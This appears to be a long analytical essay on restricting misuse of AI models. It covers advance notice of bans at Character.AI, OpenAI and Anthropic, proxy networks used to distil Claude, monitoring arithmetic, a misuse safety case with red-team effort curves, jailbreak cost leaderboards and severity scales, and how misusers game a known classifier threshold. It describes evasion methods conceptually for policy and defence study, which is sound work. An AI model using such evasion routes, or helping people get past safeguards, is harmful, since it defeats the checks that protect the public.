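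Tightening the restrictions in steps had a drawback even if users learned nothing from it. By xAI's dates, its two private products went six days without a block that @Grok already had, and people could use that time to make more images. The same objection applies to any slow restriction, whether or not the people it targets adapt, and it comes up again with the gradual bombing of North Vietnam.

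The commissioner recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine, the model behind the images, on every product until they could show that their safeguards were sufficient. The companies replied that a suspension was not warranted.

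## Restrictions announced in advance: Character.AI and OpenAI in China

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, 27 days later. In June 2024 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it began blocking customers in China and other places it does not serve. If announcing a restriction in advance helps people get around it, the effect should be easiest to find in cases like these.

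### The terms Character.AI set

Character.AI announced its restriction in advance and phased it in, but the first step came without notice. TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that the company immediately limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day. The company told Fortune (2025) that this limit would "ramp down" before the end date.

The heaviest users lost most of their chat time suddenly. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use Character.AI, cites reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on the platform. A teenager who spent all seven hours chatting would have lost five of them overnight and the other two gradually.

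Character.AI promised teenagers ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters. They could also still read their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

Character.AI explained the ban by saying that regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The company had already introduced controls against sexual dialogue with minors in October 2024, on the day the family of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued it, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More parents sued about six weeks before the ban, according to Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025).

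SiliconANGLE put the number affected at about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or roughly two million people.

To identify minors, Character.AI introduced a system that estimates users' ages partly from the characters they chat with. The system also uses login information, other activity on the platform and signals from third parties (PiunikaWeb, 2025), as well as connected social media accounts, according to Aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company, which keeps a copy of their identity document for a week. The notice period gave these adults time to correct the mistake before they lost chat altogether.

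Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the age checks the day after the announcement. Later guides for parents and schools don't resolve these doubts. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that nobody verifies ages and that users can easily enter a false one, but its guide describes the ban as still in preparation, so it may be out of date. Internet Matters, an online safety organisation, describes the ban as in force and says that anyone can open an account for ages 13 to 17 without verification, which leaves open whether a 15-year-old can pass as an adult.

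### What the teenagers did

There seems to be no published usage data or survey showing how under-18s responded. SiliconANGLE expected about 10% of users to leave the app because of the ban, but that estimate assumes every affected user would leave. Some may have stayed to make videos or reread old chats, and others may have claimed to be adults.

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* offers some evidence, but no numbers, that users give false ages. It calls the platform's age enforcement weak, says that signing up with a false age is easy, and reports anecdotally that young people still get in.

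The notice period could have helped teenagers get around the ban. A teenager who reached the two-hour limit learned that the company had classified her as a minor, and she then had almost four weeks to try other accounts while she could still chat a little on the old one. But entering a false birth date takes about a minute, so a sudden ban would probably have delayed her very little. Practice might help more against the age-estimation system, which is harder to fool, though nobody seems to have documented teenagers choosing different characters to look older.

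Some users of Character.AI move to other services. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about the platform, has a category for discussions of why people join it or leave for alternatives, including the migration tools that users have built for each other. The category isn't limited to teenagers or to the ban.

The closure of another companion app, Soulmate, shows more clearly how people respond to a warning. Its operator announced the shutdown about a week ahead. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Jaime Banks, who collected responses from 58 users around that time. Many described the loss as a death, and users often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. However, because the app had closed entirely, Soulmate's users had no reason to lie about who they were to regain access.

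Users also try to save their companions. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a paper on companion loss under China's new rules, reviews earlier research on people who preserved shared memories or moved a companion to another platform or to a model on their own computer. These people were unsure whether the copy was still the same companion. Teenagers on Character.AI had less reason to rush to copy their conversations because they could still read them after the ban, though they could no longer get replies.

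*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that, on age limits, some users of companion apps wanted stronger protection for minors but also described the apps as a source of comfort that a total ban would take away. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

### Whether a warning softens the loss

A month with a falling time limit should, in principle, let a dependent teenager get used to chatting less and find other support before the chats end, but it is uncertain whether it does. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines posts about the end of AI relationships in five Reddit communities. It describes the Character.AI ban as much needed but reports that several users called it "absolute hell".

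They also found that people who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than people whose companion a company took away. This suggests that a notice period could help by letting a user choose her own last conversation. But she could also spend the month hoping the company will change its mind. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe users who thought a change was reversible and got stuck repeatedly trying to undo it.

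Do and colleagues made the broadest comparison, collecting 30 cases in which a company had altered or ended AI companions. They found that only ten came with adequate warning and only eight with practical help, such as a way to export conversations. The researchers had enough Reddit data to measure distress in 19 cases, and used software to classify about 7.1 million posts and comments by whether they expressed, for example, loneliness or depression. They then compared the 90 days before each change with the 14 days after it, using three unrelated communities to account for general shifts in mood.

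Lack of warning had no clear effect on the immediate rise in distress. It was associated with slightly worse depression over time, with odds about 1.4% higher per day, which would add up to around a fifth over two weeks, but the 95% interval for that estimate includes zero. The link with practical help was clearer. When companies offered none, the immediate rise in the odds of a lonely post was about 49% larger.

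These results may understate the effect of a warning. Do and colleagues use a single date for each change instead of modeling the announcement separately. If they had dated the Character.AI ban from its announcement, their 14-day window would have ended on 12 November, before the chats did. If they had used 25 November, the baseline would have included distress during the notice period. A Reddit community about Character.AI also includes many adults who lost nothing.

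Do and colleagues cite an experiment that avoids the problem with dates. Kim and colleagues ended people's interactions with an immersive AI either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced feelings of loss, especially among people who were more attached. Losing an experimental companion is presumably much easier than losing one a teenager has talked to every day for a year.

### OpenAI's deadline in China

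OpenAI did not support mainland China in 2024, but developers there were building products on its models through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call a model. *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* cites a Securities Times report that OpenAI had enforced its regional limits only lightly.

In late June 2024 developers posted screenshots of an email in which OpenAI said that their organisation had sent traffic from an unsupported region and that it would block such traffic from 9 July. TechNode (2024) lists mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia and Iran among the affected regions. These regions were already unsupported, so OpenAI was announcing stricter enforcement of an existing rule. Lu points out in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that this mostly affected developers, since they were the ones using the API.

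Chinese competitors responded within about two days. Baidu offered former OpenAI customers 50 million free tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, plus more to match their OpenAI credits. Alibaba Cloud offered 22 million. *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups* puts Zhipu AI's offer at 50 million, apparently leaving out the tokens for a lighter model. Xueqiu reports 150 million, with 50 million for Zhipu's main model and 100 million for the lighter one. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that nearly ten developers besides Alibaba promised discounted migration.

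A company could accept one of these offers, test the new model on its own product and switch before 9 July. The number that did so is unknown. The offers were good publicity, and they also show that Chinese providers expected customers to look for a replacement.

The notice also helped developers who wanted to obey the rule but had trouble doing so. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one who tried to block traffic from the unsupported regions. This developer used several access keys for different projects and couldn't tell which one had caused the warning. Without notice, the developer might not have learned of the problem until a product stopped working.

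Other developers looked for ways to keep using OpenAI's service. The email said that organisations could continue if they used it from a supported region (Futu News, 2024). A company could comply by serving only customers outside China, or evade the restriction by sending its Chinese customers' requests through a server abroad. OpenAI might not be able to tell the difference.

Caixin Global (2024) reported on 26 June, almost two weeks before the block, that Chinese developers who used overseas servers had noticed no immediate impact. Because of its date, the report can't show that they avoided the block. Landian News' *Some Developers Have Received Warning Letters* only predicted that developers might still be able to use the API.

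Later reports show that people got around the restriction, but not that the advance notice helped them. In September 2025 RTÉ wrote that some people in China still reached ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed methods to get around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. By then the block had been in force for about 19 months, which gave people so much time to test ways around it that two extra weeks at the start would hardly have mattered.

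### Anthropic's overnight rule

Anthropic tightened its own regional restrictions with almost no notice. It published the new rule on 4 September 2025, and Notebookcheck reports that it took effect the next day. Anthropic already banned the use of Claude in China, but Chinese companies had kept access through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extends the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is controlled by companies based in unsupported regions, including through ownership of more than 50%.

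Anthropic's two main reasons were that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to improve their own models. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls the rule the first time a US AI company had limited sales to the country. This overlooks OpenAI's block fourteen months earlier, though Anthropic's may have been the first such limit based on ownership.

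A company can get around a restriction based on location in an afternoon by renting a server abroad, but it can't easily change its owners. To keep using Claude, a company barred because of its ownership therefore has to hide its identity, for instance by buying access from a reseller.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes large-scale concealment of this kind. On 23 February 2026, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

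| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and image analysis |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |

The developers bought access through proxy services, which run large pools of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

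Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies with high confidence, based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Anthropic competes with all three and uses the case to argue for US export controls on chips, so its account deserves some caution. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

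These networks can't be counted as a response to the September rule, because Anthropic doesn't say when most of the activity began. Some of it may have started earlier, when the three companies were already excluded for being in China. The networks do show that people can evade a restriction on a large scale even without a deadline to prepare for.

An organised group that can change its plans quickly needs little warning to get around a new rule. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

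### When a deadline is worth beating

| | Notice | Most useful thing to do with the time | What anyone has reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, 2025 | 27 days, with a two-hour daily limit from the start | Find other support, or prepare an account with a false age | Distress, and anecdotes about false ages |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About two weeks | Switch to another provider, or send traffic through another country | Offers from competitors, but no count of who switched or evaded |
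| Anthropic, 2025 | One day | Very little | Large networks of fraudulent accounts, most with no known starting date |

Orderly exit is easiest to see in OpenAI's case. If the block had been sudden, Baidu and Alibaba would presumably have made the same offers, and customers would have ended up with the same providers. But the customers' products might have been down for days while they tested a replacement. The notice mainly spared them that interruption, and it did the same for companies that were setting up a foreign server.

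Advance notice of a restriction is more dangerous when people can stockpile the model's output. A developer that wants training data can collect millions of answers before the deadline and use them indefinitely. A teenager can't stockpile future conversations, and most companies that build on an API can't predict what their customers will ask.

Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba a three-month campaign of 151 million exchanges. At an even rate, two weeks' notice of an effective block would have allowed about 23 million exchanges before it took effect, more than all three campaigns in the February report combined. This estimate is hypothetical, and no report from any of these cases describes anyone rushing to use a model before the cutoff.

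Character.AI's terms would have made a last-minute rush difficult. The daily limit took effect with the announcement, so users the company recognised as minors could not chat all day during the last month. A developer worried about stockpiling could similarly cap each customer's usage until the deadline, although this would work poorly against someone with 20,000 accounts.

Most of the behaviour in these cases can be explained without the advance notice. Teenagers lie about their age whenever a service has an age limit, and Chinese companies want access to American models because they find them useful. To measure the effect of notice, a company would have to warn a random subset of users, then compare how many in each group left, moved or came back under a false identity. Character.AI could have randomly varied the length of the notice, for instance by giving some teenagers two weeks and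 others six. It would have had to weigh what it learned against giving some of them longer access to a product it had just decided was unsuitable for them.

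## Effort, cost and the choice of another model

A Chinese company barred from Claude can buy access from a reseller, and a teenager can give Character.AI a false birth date. Each workaround takes some effort, and some people will decide not to bother. A restriction can therefore reduce harm even if a determined person can always get past it. How much it helps depends on how much effort it adds, how much effort people seeking to misuse the model will put up with, and what they could get from another model instead.

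### Monitoring that misses most requests

*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, shows how even weak monitoring can catch someone who needs many answers. Suppose someone needs 100 answers from a model to build a biological weapon, and the developer's monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each request. The chance of asking all 100 questions unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so the developer would catch this person about 99.4% of the time.

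The chance of being caught depends heavily on the number of requests. Someone who needs 30 answers gets caught about 79% of the time, while someone who needs a single decisive answer gets caught only 5% of the time. The essay's author doubts that a few very good answers would be enough, but concedes that they might be. The number of misusers also matters, because if 200 people try, about one gets through on average. The author proposes that the developer shut the service down or strengthen the monitoring once the FBI has more than three open investigations into such attempts.

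According to the essay, cybercrime allows more room for error because a model mainly makes hackers' labour cheaper and the harm is spread over a great many requests. Keeping cybercrime requests below 100,000 in total might be enough to keep the damage under $100 million.

Redwood Research treats getting caught as the end of the attempt. Users of the biology service would have to show a passport, and the developer would ban anyone it caught and report them to the FBI. Where identity checks are weaker, a ban may only cause a delay, as it did for the operator of the virology platform. If each ban delays a misuser by three days, 100 requests with a 5% risk of a ban each would lead to an average of five bans and 15 days of delay. Only some people would give up over that, so the developer needs to estimate how patient misusers are.

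### From a red team's hours to an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could make such an estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. This one concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work.

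The developer starts with a set of harmful requests that experts consider representative of what a novice would ask. A red team, meaning people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each member has spent and how many requests the model has fulfilled by then. Graders score each answer between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer of the same model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each member, showing requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate the effort needed to get any given number of requests answered.

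Bans would interrupt the red-teaming and make the results erratic, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, lets them continue, and adds a time penalty to their score. The developer bases the size of the penalty on a second red team's attempts to get around the identity checks. Experts then adjust the penalty to account for illegal methods that the second team can't try.

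The effort curve then goes into a model of harm. Experts estimate how many attempts people make per year (*a*) and how much damage a successful one does (*D*). They also estimate *f*(*t*), which describes how many people would give their attempt a total of *t* days, and *p*(*t*), the chance that someone who spends *t* days succeeds. The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

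The developer works this out for a world without the assistant, for the assistant without safeguards, and for the assistant with them. Only *p* differs between the three. The safeguards enter through a second equation:

$$p_{\text{with}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{without}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number a novice would make per day, and *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get all *r* requests past the safeguards. A novice still reaches the same chance of success, but later, because evading the safeguards adds time.

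Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and makes two a day, so she would finish in 30 days without safeguards. For simplicity, she has no chance of success before the last answer and a 10% chance afterwards. The red team needed 20 days to get 60 such requests past the safeguards, and adding that delay means she finishes on day 50. If 100 people start in a year, and 40 would keep going for 30 days but only 15 for 50 days, the safeguards reduce expected successes from 4 to 1.5.

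Some people would have succeeded without the assistant. If a novice could reach the same 10% chance in 70 days on their own, and ten people a year would spend that long, one success a year would happen anyway. Clymer and colleagues subtract this baseline and call the rest uplift, the annual version of a capability gain. In the example, uplift falls from 3 successes to 0.5, so safeguards that anyone could evade in 20 days have removed five-sixths of the harm the assistant would have added.

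A safeguard can at most reduce the risk to that baseline. The second equation doesn't include this limit. If evasion took 50 days, the assisted route would take 80, and the formula would give fewer successes than there would be without the assistant. In practice, the ten patient people would stop asking the assistant and use their other means.

### What has to be true of the misusers

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model and acknowledge that some are false, but they argue that a developer can still choose values that overstate the risk. The assumptions about persistence matter most here.

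The patience of misusers, *f*(*t*), is the same in all three worlds. Refusals neither discourage them nor make them more determined, and a day spent fighting the safeguards uses up as much patience as a day spent on the project. In Kireyev's logs, however, refusals clearly discouraged only some groups of users, so the developer would have to know which kind of users it has.

Two further assumptions are that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that each attempt is independent of the others. These assumptions leave out users who take half of their questions to another company's model and users who learn from other misusers. People do trade jailbreaks on Telegram, and one shared method can cut the evasion time for everyone at once.

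The time needed to evade a restriction matters only relative to the length of the user's project. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system eventually failed. This is a large improvement in robustness, and the delay might stop nearly everyone who is merely curious. But Davies was discussing universal jailbreaks, which a misuser can reuse, so spending seven hours once would add little to a month of work. A novice working alone would need longer than a red-teamer.

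In this model, warning people about a restriction shortens the time they need to evade it, and nothing else in the equations has to change. Clymer and colleagues give their red team at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have, so their estimate of harm already accounts for informed misusers. A developer could measure how much publishing the restriction helps misusers by running a second red team that knows nothing in advance and comparing the two teams' curves. If the curves nearly coincide, keeping the restriction secret would have provided very little protection.

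### Keeping the estimate current

Once the assistant is public, far more people look for weaknesses than any developer could hire for a red team. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing for as long as the assistant is available. The red team can search for months, read public forums, and buy jailbreaks on black markets with a novice's budget. Each discovery changes the effort curve, so the developer reruns the harm model.

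If the new estimate suggests that risk will pass the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The one-month limit is arbitrary, but a simulation shows how to check whether it is short enough. In the simulation, novices start their attempts at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the example settings, one month was soon enough because risk took three months to pass the threshold, since even a novice with full access needs time to finish.

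This works only for slow kinds of harm. If a jailbroken model could help someone do great damage within days, the developer would react too late, and Clymer and colleagues don't resolve that case. They also call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Its result depends directly on how many novices would attempt something terrible in a given year and how long they'd persist, and nobody knows either number.

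### The price of breaking four models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) measured effort in money instead of days in *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak elements, mostly from public sources, and used software to combine them at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

Timm and colleagues tried the candidates on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A candidate first had to work on half of eight requests in one domain, and then on half of another 24. They tried each candidate that passed both rounds on all 72 requests for that domain, and counted it as a universal jailbreak if automated graders judged that it worked on at least 75% of them.

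| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; over $14,200 if one exists |

The last column contains both an average cost and a statistical lower bound. The $58 is the total cost of the random search against Grok, divided by 63. The $14,200 is the lower bound, not an amount anyone spent on a single jailbreak. When none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share of working ones is probably below about 0.3%, so someone searching the same way should expect to test hundreds more. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding one jailbreak this way would cost at least $14,200.

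Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one jailbreak, but must also make sure it is reliable. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of doing this separately for each domain and discount jailbreaks that are minor variants of each other. By this measure, jailbreaking Grok cost between $102 and $206 in four domains, and jailbreaking Gemini cost between $307 and $581. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives only $24 for Grok's cyber domain, presumably using the simple average.

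In biology, the fifth domain, the random search found nothing against any of the four models. The announcement doesn't account for this result when it says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested. A misuser whose biology request Fable 5 refuses therefore wouldn't have found an easy substitute among these models.

That result is less secure than the others. The automated graders missed a third of the successful jailbreak attempts in biology, according to human checks. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to pass. Ten of the expert's candidates still passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so reaching 75% was possible.

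Against Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates worked, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert relied only on general experience of what tends to succeed and didn't tailor the candidates to a particular model or domain. A published list of forbidden topics would have added little to that experience.

### What the prices leave out

The dollar figures are for a misuser who already has FAR.AI's software. They include the cost of sending requests and confirming that a jailbreak works, but not the cost of losing accounts, although someone who sends thousands of requests about nerve agents would presumably lose a few. For misusers without the software, Timm and colleagues consider the figures useful for ranking the models but not for estimating actual costs.

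The FAR.AI researchers also left out every method that adapts an attack to a model's responses. Those methods are often more complex and expensive, but a well-funded group would use them against a strong safeguard. Finding no successful attack on two models therefore doesn't show that none exists. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave heads FAR.AI and co-wrote its comparison.

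The graders also did not check whether the answers were correct. A jailbroken model can give a confident, detailed but useless answer, although Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks only slightly reduce the abilities of the most capable models.

Later tests partly support the ranking. In August, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* gave Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 and Grok 4.5 a score of 45.20, the lowest of all the models it ranked. The earlier Grok 4.3 scored 70.28, so the newer Grok gave misusers a model that was both more capable and easier to exploit. FAR.AI's own comparison of the two Grok models was more mixed. It found no biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, but at least as many jailbreaks as for Grok 4.3 in every other domain.

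On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, and safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. The second finding matters because the effort model depends on repeated attempts taking substantial effort. If a safeguard weakens the longer someone tries to get past it, patient misusers gain more from each extra hour than the first hours would suggest.

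The tracker's rankings also vary by type of attack. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. A model that resists such instructions won't necessarily refuse a user who asks for help with a weapon.

### When misusers go elsewhere

FAR.AI concludes from its prices that someone refused by one model will probably try several others, so the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest models within reach. The subtitle of its announcement is blunter: "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

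The blunt version would be true only if every blocked misuser switched to another model and it worked equally well for them. FAR.AI tested only the models, so its results don't show how many people would switch. A hypothetical example shows how much that number matters.

Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and 10% of them succeed at something harmful, which makes 100 successes. After the developer introduces a restriction, 400 persist and still succeed at the old rate, 300 switch to another model where only 2% succeed, and 300 stop. Those who persist account for 40 successes and those who switch account for 6. Successes fall from 100 to 46, even though the restriction didn't lower the success rate among people who kept using the original model.

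The next version of the example still has 400 users who persist, but varies how many of the other 600 switch to another model and how good that model is. Those who don't switch give up.

| Number who switch | Successes if 2% of switchers succeed | If 5% succeed | If 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 300 | 46 | 55 | 70 |
| 600 | 52 | 70 | 100 |

The bottom right corner shows the case described in FAR.AI's subtitle. Everyone who leaves finds an equally useful model, so the restriction only moves 600 misusers to where the developer can't see them. If the alternative is poor, successes fall by about half even when everyone switches.

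The same arithmetic applies to what misusers learn about a restriction. Suppose that a public notice leads 100 of the 300 people who would have stopped to continue instead. If they switch to the weaker model, they add two successes. If the notice shows them how to get through and they persist at the 10% rate, they add ten. Disclosing how a restriction works is therefore more dangerous, because it could lead to the second outcome, while disclosing only that the restriction exists mostly leads to the first.

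The example overstates the restriction's effect by giving everyone the same initial chance of success. People who persist are probably more skilled than people who stop. Suppose that the 400 had a 20% chance and the other 600 about 3.3%, again giving 100 successes in total. If switching still cuts a person's chance to a fifth, the 300 switchers produce only two successes, but the 400 produce 80. The restriction has turned away as many people as before but prevented 18 successes instead of 54. A developer that counted only the users who left would think it had done equally well in both cases.

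The example also treats every success as equally harmful. Someone who succeeds with a weaker model may do less damage, which would be a benefit of the restriction. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher who ended up with its weakest models got mostly clerical help.

Whether real alternatives are closer to 2% or 10% depends on the task. In F5's August ranking, Grok 4.5 scored 53.8% for average capability and Fable 5 scored 59.9%. By that measure, a cybercriminal who moved from Fable to a jailbroken Grok would lose fairly little capability. But an average can hide a large difference in one skill, and a single model may be far ahead on the most dangerous tasks. Research on combining models suggests that someone can sometimes do more with several models than with any one of them, so testing each model alone can understate the danger.

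### Open-weight models and the value of a delay

Open-weight models differ from other alternatives because, once people have downloaded one, its developer can't report them, ban them or withdraw the model through a later update. An open-weight model from Nvidia had the fifth-highest security score in F5's ranking, 0.03 points behind Claude Opus 5. Its safeguards benefit a company that wants to run the model as published, but they do little to stop a misuser, who can remove them.

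Open-weight models are limited as a tool for misuse because the best of them lag behind the best closed ones. The length of this lag determines how long a restriction on a closed model can keep a particular ability from people. If the lag is nine months, a developer that restricts a newly dangerous skill today keeps it from most misusers for up to nine months, and then anyone with suitable computers can have it. After that, the restriction no longer stops an organised group, but it still stops people who lack the equipment or don't know about the open-weight alternative.

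Nine months can help a lot if software companies use the time to repair the flaws that the new model finds before attackers have a model that finds them too. This is the purpose of giving defenders early access to Mythos. Clymer and colleagues point out that their equations can also account for such measures, which lower the damage per success or the chance of success, while a safeguard raises the time it takes.

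The lag also differs from skill to skill. In Anthropic's tests, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5, so there was no lag for those flaws. Blocking Fable from finding them would have hindered defenders without hindering attackers.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Two rating schemes from 2026 make this comparison with the alternatives their starting point. Both cover jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July, with five levels from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one before. A jailbreak gets points on four counts:

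- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

The points add up to a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a jailbreak exposes a single very serious flaw, or if nobody can fix the weakness soon. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other qualities.

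Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability that became public in December 2021. It compares two hypothetical jailbroken models, one that finds the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, and one that finds it today, when every scanner detects it. The first jailbreak gets a serious rating and the second gets 0, although both models do the same thing.

The Frontier Model Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, has the same four parts, each scored from 0 to 3, and gives the most weight to capability gain. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. The top score for gain goes to a jailbreak that makes a model about as useful for attacks as it would be without safeguards. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood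 a website with traffic would score zero, because attackers can already buy that service or ask a less restricted model. The Forum adds that developers should still address a jailbreak that scores zero, but that ordinary procedures are enough.

Both schemes consider how secret a jailbreak is. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that is already public gets full points for being easy to find, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets none. Because the points apply to the jailbreak and not the restriction, a developer could publish exactly what it blocks without raising this part of the score, as long as the ways around it stayed hard to find.

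When several models are weak, measuring jailbreaks against the alternatives can leave every company with a low rating. If Grok helps with a certain attack after $206 of searching, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 adds almost nothing, and Anthropic could rate it near zero. xAI could say the same about Grok once a third model had the same weakness. Each company would be right about its own contribution, but attackers would still have the ability, and no company would have a high rating as a reason to act. The Minimal Standard that FAR.AI published with its comparison avoids this problem because it tests whether a model withstands a fixed set of known attacks, regardless of what other models do. However, a developer following it could spend heavily on blocking help that every attacker already has.

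A moving baseline also leaves room for judgement about which tools count as available, and the developer usually makes that judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome Anthropic's draft as the start of a common scale, but they object that developers grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. They argue that developers have a reason to play jailbreaks down, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They want an independent organisation to do the grading eventually. Until then, they ask developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert to check a grade, and to let researchers appeal it.

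## Models and experiments on people who learn a rule

The effort model measures how long a misuser needs to get past a safeguard, but it doesn't cover how a developer should set a rule that people will study. Researchers have worked on that problem for banks, spam filters, airports and wildlife parks, mostly without AI models in mind. Their work helps identify when publishing a rule benefits misusers, and a few experiments show what people do once they know how a defence works.

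### Why a known rule has to be stricter

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose its pupils by counting the books at home, parents could buy them by the crate and never open one. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turn this problem into a game with two players. The first publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects each case. The second knows the rule and can change a case from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 1 to the second player and rejection is worth −1, so the second player's payoff is

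$$f(y)-c(x,y)$$

The first player wants each decision to match what the original case deserved, so unread books shouldn't help anyone.

Someone whose case the rule would reject gets −1 by leaving it alone and 1 − *c* by changing it enough to pass, where *c* is the payoff lost in making the change. People therefore disguise a case when *c* is less than 2, the difference between the payoffs for acceptance and rejection. A rule-maker who knows *c* can allow for this.

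Suppose a classifier scores requests to an AI model from 0 to 100, and requests scoring 60 or more are dangerous. A misuser can lower her request's score, for instance by leaving out a telling detail. Each point takes 2/15 of a unit of effort, and she will spend anything less than 2 units to get through, so she will lower the score by anything less than 15 points. If the developer blocks every request that scores *T* or more, her request gets through whenever its original score was below *T* + 15. To stop every request that started at 60 or more, the developer needs *T* + 15 = 60, so the cut-off has to fall to 45.

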